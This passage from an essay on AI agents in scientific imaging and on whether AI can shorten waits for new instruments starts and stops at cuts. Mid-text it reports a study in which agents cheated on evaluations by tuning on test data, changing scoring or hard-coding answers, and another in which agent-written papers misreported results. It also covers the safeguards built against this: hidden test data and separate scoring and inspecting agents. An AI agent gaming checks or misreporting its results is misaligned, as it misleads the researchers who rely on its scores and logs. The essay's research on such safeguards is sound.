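Both penalties assume that the layers are different. This was true of the simulated sample, but a real chip can have a connection that runs straight through several layers, and the regularizer might weaken it in one of them. The best regularizer for the chip carries a similar risk. It removes grid artifacts by suppressing the strongest repeating patterns in the image, but chips also contain regular rows of metal lines, so it could remove real structure too. The regularizers are readable code, so an expert can at least spot such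 assumptions before using one.

### Running the instrument

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, November 2026) reports three experiments that a team of agents ran at a synchrotron in New York State. One scientist directed the agents, and the sessions totaled more than 50 active hours. The agents measured how each spot on films made of tiny crystals scattered X-rays and mapped how the crystals were arranged. This is simpler than ptychography, which requires reconstructing an image from diffraction patterns.

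A lead agent coordinated four others. One operated the instrument, another analyzed the data, a third set up the program that chose the next spot to measure, and a fourth made live plots. The agents wrote code that connected established scientific programs, which did the numerical work.

Setting up this kind of automated experiment used to take three experts about six hours. With the agents, it took one scientist about two. When the scientist changed the goal or another important setting, the first measurement under the new setting came a median of 22 minutes after the request. The six-hour figure comes from earlier practice at the same instrument, not a controlled comparison, but the time saved is large enough to matter when a research group has only a few days at a synchrotron.

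The scientist chose the goals, such as finding where the rod-shaped crystals stood upright or locating the boundary of a region. The lead agent made 53–58% of the decisions about proposed ideas, and the scientist made 31–38%, but many of the lead agent's decisions were about its own proposals. When the proposer and the decision-maker were different, the scientist made slightly more than half of the decisions.

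The lead agent introduced about half of the errors (45–61%, depending on the session) and caught 41–48% of all errors, including many of its own. Agents also corrected the scientist, who once gave them the wrong data folder and once gave them a value off by a factor of ten.

The scientist's most useful corrections often came from looking at the plots. The agents had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 millimeters, and the lead agent confirmed the setting, but the scientist noticed that the points still lay on a 0.05-millimeter grid. An agent then found and fixed the fault in the code. The scientist also saw that the software was reporting crystal orientations where the data contained no real peak.

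Claude Opus 5.5 classified the messages behind these percentages. Human reviewers didn't always agree with its labels, but the main findings held up when the researchers counted only the cases that two OpenAI models had confirmed. The larger limitation is that only one scientist took part, at one instrument.

A mistake in running an instrument can also damage equipment. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends building physical limits into the control software rather than relying on the agent to respect them. In one system at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron near Chicago, an agent can read a motor's position during a scan, but the control software refuses any command to move the motor. This can't prevent a conflict with someone who moves the motor without going through that software.

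### Judging the image

Agents can't yet replace the person who looks at the results. Maier and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 kept missing very clear artifacts in CT images, so they relied instead on numerical scores, which need a known object or a trusted reference.

Ptychi-Evolve can also work without a reference image. An expert can rate each image from 0 to 1 and describe its faults, or an AI model that accepts images can do the rating. The researchers guide this model with either rated examples or a written description of what a good image looks like, such as sharp edges, an even background and no ringing (false ripples beside edges). But all three experiments used reference images, so they don't show how well the search works when an expert or AI model rates the images instead.

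An AI judge that scores clean images higher could steer the search toward methods that remove real details. Suppose a chip has a faint defect. One regularizer keeps the defect along with some noise, and another removes both. The judge gives the second image a higher score because its background is more even, so the system bases its next attempts on the regularizer that erased the defect. If the defect barely affects the recorded data, checking the image's fit to the data won't reveal that the defect is missing.

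Numerical scores can also be biased toward smooth images. In the tests on low-dose CT scans, several methods had a structural similarity of 0.82 to 0.95 even though their pixel errors were no smaller than those of filtered back-projection. Maier and colleagues explain that smooth images score higher on structural similarity.

A long search makes a judge's errors more harmful. Suppose a judge scores 100 regularizers, and its random errors vary as much as their real quality does. The winner's score will typically be about 3.5 standard deviations of real quality above the average, but only half of that lead will reflect real quality. If the judge consistently favors smooth images, a longer search will tend to find smoother ones, and asking the same judge several times won't correct that bias.

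Agents can also inflate scores that they calculate themselves. Luthra and colleagues cite this as a reason to keep complete records, and their main evidence is a pilot study by Zhong and colleagues. In 5 of its 12 tasks, agents cheated on the evaluation by testing a model only on favorable examples, using the test data for tuning, changing the scoring method, or writing the answers directly into the program. Luthra and colleagues also cite a study in which most agent-written papers reported results that didn't match the experiment logs.

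Zhong and colleagues then repaired the tasks and hid the test data from the agent doing the work. A second agent calculated the score, and a third inspected the record for cheating. The inspectors caught every known case of cheating from the pilot when the researchers tested them on it, and they flagged no runs in the main experiment. Because the researchers changed several things at once, their results don't show how much of the improvement came from separating the scoring from the work.

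These safeguards work because the hidden test data come with correct answers. For an object that nobody has seen before, even an independent and honest judge can choose the wrong image. A laboratory can partly solve this problem by creating some correct answers itself. In MRI, for example, it can add lesions to real scans, as researchers did with the cyst that a U-Net erased, and deduct points from any reconstruction method that erases them, however clean its image looks. The agent must not know where the lesions are. A radiologist should choose lesions that resemble real disease, because the search will favor methods that preserve only the kinds of detail that the test includes.

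## How much waiting for new instruments software could remove

Today's AI agents still need people to describe an instrument correctly and to judge its images. Even if AI systems learned to do both as well as the best scientists, and much faster, researchers would still have to wait for someone to build detectors, lasers and telescopes. People disagree about how much of the total wait would remain.

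### The case that intelligence can get around slow hardware

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology and neuroscience, is optimistic in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He estimates that biology gets about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. They are often broad tools for measuring or altering living things, and his examples include advanced microscopes, gene editing and genome sequencing. He thinks AI smarter than most Nobel Prize winners could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

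He gives three reasons. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. And they often started as small projects that nobody expected much from.

The four imaging methods partly support Amodei. Rodenburg helped develop three of the main ptychography methods, one of which could probably have come a decade sooner, and Betzig and Hess built their microscope in a living room. The Event Horizon Telescope fits the pattern badly because most of its delay came from equipment, not a missing idea. Amodei also lists only successes, so his examples would leave out any equally clever people who spent years on ideas that failed for lack of a part.

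Amodei expects the speed of the physical world and the lack of data to limit how much delay intelligence can remove. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose among them. He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a year, partly because microscopes and other hardware have to go through several versions before they work. But he expects AI to work around such limits over time, for instance by helping to build a bigger accelerator.

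*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, argues that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. In its economic model, discoveries get harder to find and extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so reaching that pace requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold. Even in the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort.

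The paper assumes that the necessary growth is 10,000-fold, to allow for the delays that experiments and equipment will cause. In its account, overall progress depends on the average field, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if particle physics made no progress. Experimental fields could reuse old data, run simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on planning the most useful experiments.

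The point about averages is correct, but it doesn't help someone who is waiting for a particular microscope. The allowance for experiments may also have the wrong form, because asking for ten times as much thinking makes sense only if more thinking can replace the missing equipment. It can't if a detector takes five years to make however clever its designers are.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, best known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argue that thinking can often replace experiments. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they write that a better reasoner may realize that earlier observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test, or run many rough tests at once and untangle the results. They compare this to designing space probes. Launching a second probe is very expensive, so engineers pack the first one with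 general equipment they can control from Earth. ALMA's spare card slots were useful for a similar reason.

Their historical examples are less convincing. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year plan, a speed-up of only 1.15 times, and they credit better equipment as well as better methods. They also note that general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit years before the 1919 eclipse observations confirmed the theory. That is a fair example of using old data to answer a new question. But old data can also conflict, as the two earlier estimates of M87*'s mass did. Perhaps a better analysis would have shown which estimate was wrong, but the separate measurement came from the Event Horizon Telescope.

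### What one slow step does to the total

The opposing argument relies on Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. Karthik Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that AI can accelerate, and S is how many times faster that share becomes.

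Suppose a new instrument takes ten years and algorithm work accounts for 30% of that time. If AI makes the algorithm work instant, the project takes seven years, a speed-up of 1/0.7, or 1.43. An AI only ten times as fast as people would save 2.7 of the three years, so a faster one could save at most another 0.3 years. Duraisamy gets about the same speed-up for commercial aviation, guessing that AI can address 30% of what slows the industry down. For pure mathematics he guesses 90%, which allows a tenfold speed-up.

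Faster software may save even less than three years. If one team writes the software while another spends seven years building the hardware, the instrument is ready after seven years whether the software takes three years or a day. The Event Horizon Telescope was close to this situation, since the imaging algorithm CLEAN had been available since the 1970s.

Some waits are purely logistical. The South Pole Telescope recorded data for the Event Horizon Telescope's campaign in April 2017, though it did not observe M87*. No flights leave the station between February and October, so the disks did not reach a processing center in Massachusetts until December 13 (Event Horizon Telescope, 2017).

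The result from Amdahl's law changes greatly if AI speeds up physical work too. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, estimate that future AI could make thinking tasks up to 100 times faster and laboratory tasks up to 25 times faster. At those speeds, the algorithm work for the ten-year instrument would take 11 days, and everything else would take a little over three months.

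But those figures probably don't apply to building instruments. The evidence for fast laboratory work includes robots that pick bacterial colonies and run many small chemical reactions in parallel, which is unlike making a detector or a telescope. Even in biomedicine, the eight senior researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted doubted that experiments would speed up that much. One protein-engineering project in their review took six months, including shipping delays, although its developers thought continuous operation could cut this to one or two weeks.

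### Shorter waits or more projects

Amodei's tenfold gain doesn't necessarily conflict with a speed-up of 1.43, because Amodei is counting discoveries per year and Duraisamy is measuring how long a piece of work takes. If a field runs ten seven-year instrument projects at once instead of one, it gets ten times as many instruments, but none arrives sooner. Amodei relies partly on this effect. He thinks most major discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue many at once.

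*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) calls this Gustafson's law and predicts that it will help mainly with routine tasks, which would exclude much of what Amodei has in mind. Money is another limit. Ten teams could each find $50,000 for a microscope like the one Betzig and Hess built, but they couldn't each afford an observatory like ALMA. All eight biomedical researchers also named the time scientists take to adopt new tools as a critical bottleneck, so a field that got ten new kinds of microscope a year might need a long time to put them to use.

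### When software makes the new instrument unnecessary

Amdahl's law assumes that the project goes ahead. If a better algorithm can get the answer from an existing machine, the seven years of hardware work are unnecessary too. The existing machine must record the detail clearly enough to distinguish it from noise. Researchers must understand the machine well enough to write a correct forward model, and the prior must not assume the answer. They also need a way to check the result without the new instrument.

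The overall gain depends on how often all of these conditions hold. Suppose they hold for a fraction q of planned instruments, and that getting and checking the answer then takes one year. Every other project takes seven. The average wait in years is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 7 = 7 − 6q

If software replaces a quarter of the instruments, the average wait falls to 5.5 years, 1.8 times shorter than the original ten. If it replaces half, the average wait falls to four years, 2.5 times shorter than the original. To make the average wait ten times shorter, software would have to replace every instrument.

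Learned MRI meets the conditions best, at least at moderate acceleration, because the scanner already exists and records most of the data needed for an image. Localization in 1995 failed the first condition because an ordinary fluorescence image of a crowded cell didn't contain the positions of separate molecules. The early Event Horizon Telescope array also recorded too little information.

In electron microscopy, ptychography can replace the aberration corrector, which is an expensive part. *Electron Ptychography* (2025), a review by Clark and Nellist, calls the results without a corrector highly encouraging, but says it is too early to know how widely laboratories will adopt the approach. Correctors had already existed for more than two decades, so software didn't shorten the wait for their invention, but it may spare a laboratory the wait for several million dollars in funding, which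 can take just as long.

### How much unused information instruments record

Nobody seems to have counted how many instruments record useful information that their software doesn't use. Pinkard and colleagues' method could help with a survey because it works on raw recordings. Some of the information may be in patterns that people usually throw away, such as speckle, the grainy pattern that laser light makes when it scatters. Engineers have traditionally tried to suppress speckle, but neural networks can now extract information from it.

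Recording more information doesn't guarantee a better image. *Designing lensless imaging systems to maximize information capture* (2025) compared two sets of computer-optimized designs, and the set that recorded more information generally gave worse reconstructions. The paper suggests that the reconstruction algorithm was too limited to use all the information, or that some of the information was irrelevant to the image. A better algorithm would help only in the first case.

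Physics also sets a ceiling. Dwyer and Paganin (2023), in *Quantum and Classical Fisher Information in Four-Dimensional Scanning Transmission Electron Microscopy*, calculated the limit for ptychography and other methods that scan an electron beam and record a diffraction pattern at each position. They used Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a quantity:

variance ≥ 1/I ≥ 1/J

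For these scanning methods, the information that survives detection (I) is at most about half of the information in the electron wave after it leaves the sample (J). They therefore need at least about twice the smallest dose that quantum mechanics allows. At the same dose, the variance is at least about twice the minimum, so the typical error, which is its square root, is at least about 1.4 times the minimum.

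Software can't recover the missing half, because it is lost when the detector records the diffraction pattern. A conventional electron microscope with an ideal phase plate reaches the quantum limit for all the detail its lens transmits, though ptychography can record finer detail. The calculation assumes a thin sample that scatters weakly, which reasonably describes a small protein. A biologist whose protein can barely survive the minimum dose therefore has good reason to wait for a phase plate.

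Software can run out of unused information for one measurement long before it does for another. In the praseodymium scandate crystal that Chen and colleagues imaged, most of the blur in the atoms as seen from above came from their vibration, so even a perfect instrument would hardly have sharpened them. Depth resolution could still improve. It was about 3.9 nanometers in the experiment, but in simulations of a crystal 15 nanometers thick, the same method located single foreign atoms with a depth blur of 0.9 to 2.0 nanometers, depending on the element.

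New hardware gives software new data to work with. Electron ptychography, for example, improved quickly once it had a better detector. Suppose a field gets a new instrument every ten years and needs five years to extract everything from its data. Instant analysis would finish this work five years earlier, but the next instrument would still arrive ten years after the last, so in the long run the field would advance only as fast as new instruments arrived.

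### Reprocessing old recordings

Archived data can be analyzed without waiting for an instrument, and for some questions they are the only option, since no new telescope can observe M87* as it was in 2013. Wielgus, Akiyama and colleagues reanalyzed data that small early versions of the Event Horizon Telescope had recorded in 2009, 2011, 2012 and 2013 (*Monitoring the Morphology of M87\* in 2009–2017 with the Event Horizon Telescope*, 2020). The data contained too little information for an image, so they fitted simple shapes to the data, using a method based on the 2017 analysis. The results were consistent with a lopsided ring about 40 microarcseconds across in every year, and its brightest part was in a different place in 2013 than in 2017.

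That was a new finding from old recordings, but it depended on newer hardware, because the 2017 image provided the reason to fit a ring. Earlier studies of the same source had measured its size as about 40 microarcseconds, with large uncertainties. A brilliant analyst in 2013 could have fitted a ring to the data, but probably couldn't have shown that a ring described them better than a blob.

Many archives have also lost the data that a new method would need. Slides from the Event Horizon Telescope (2019) show the data shrinking from petabytes of raw signals to terabytes after the signals are combined, megabytes after calibration, and kilobytes in the finished image. At 32 gigabits per second, one site records about 14 terabytes an hour. Vincent Fish of the MIT Haystack Observatory wrote on the Event Horizon Telescope website that keeping so much data had traditionally been too expensive,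 so the disks were erased and reused. The team still had the 2017 disks when the article was written. Anyone can try a new imaging algorithm on the calibrated data, but testing a new way of combining the raw signals would require the original disks.

Hospitals have a similar problem, because their archives usually contain finished images without the phase. Saving more raw data now would give future algorithms more information to use, and would cost much less than new scanners. Some observatories already do this. The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico collapsed in 2020, but Berkeley Lab's *Continuing Arecibo's Legacy* describes efforts to preserve its archive of more than three petabytes.

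### When checking becomes the slowest step

If AI makes it easy to produce images and hypotheses, researchers may spend most of their time finding out which ones are right. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent checking what AI produced. These are the scientists' own estimates, and the study comes largely from Google, which sells AI, though that gives it little reason to exaggerate the backlog.

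Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that nearly half of scientists have a growing backlog and describes the problem as a gap between what researchers can predict and what they can validate. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that some fields will speed up more than others, depending on how well they close that gap. It suggests letting AI systems order physical experiments as a service. A synchrotron could probably offer scans this way, but such a service could not supply a second Event Horizon Telescope.

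The strongest confirmation of the 2019 image of M87* appeared in 2024, but the telescopes had recorded the data for it in 2018, before the first image was published. Analysis therefore probably caused much of the delay, and faster software or more capable AI could have shortened it.

Medical checks are harder to speed up. The study of accelerated prostate scans included 120 patients, and its estimate of how the sixfold scan changed accuracy was uncertain by about 0.085 in either direction. If the uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of patients, reducing it to 0.02 would take about 2,200 patients, including roughly 450 with cancer. AI can't make that many patients arrive sooner, but if hospitals had kept the raw scans and biopsy results of past patients, researchers could run much of this test without scanning anyone again.

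### Cheaper measurements and new kinds of measurement

Most of the clearest savings from software so far are on measurements people could already make. Accelerated knee scans are used for the same diagnoses as conventional ones, and Fourier ptychography gives a cheap lens the resolution of a better one. These savings can be smaller than they look. If a knee scan takes 10 minutes and changing patients takes another 10, halving the scan time raises the number of patients from three an hour to four, which is useful but far from double.

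New kinds of measurement have usually needed something physical as well, such as the switchable proteins behind the first maps of single molecules. But once that physical component exists, software can make its benefits widely available. In 1995, our biologist with the 50-nanometer question would have been stuck, but today the biologist can buy suitable labels and use them with an ordinary microscope.

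Faster measurements can also let researchers answer new questions. ANNA-PALM, for example, made it practical to image a thousand cells instead of about ten. If one cell in 500 has an unusual arrangement of microtubules, a sample of ten has a 2% chance of including at least one such cell, and a sample of 1,000 has about an 86% chance. The biologist would still have to check that the network hadn't made the unusual cell look like the others.
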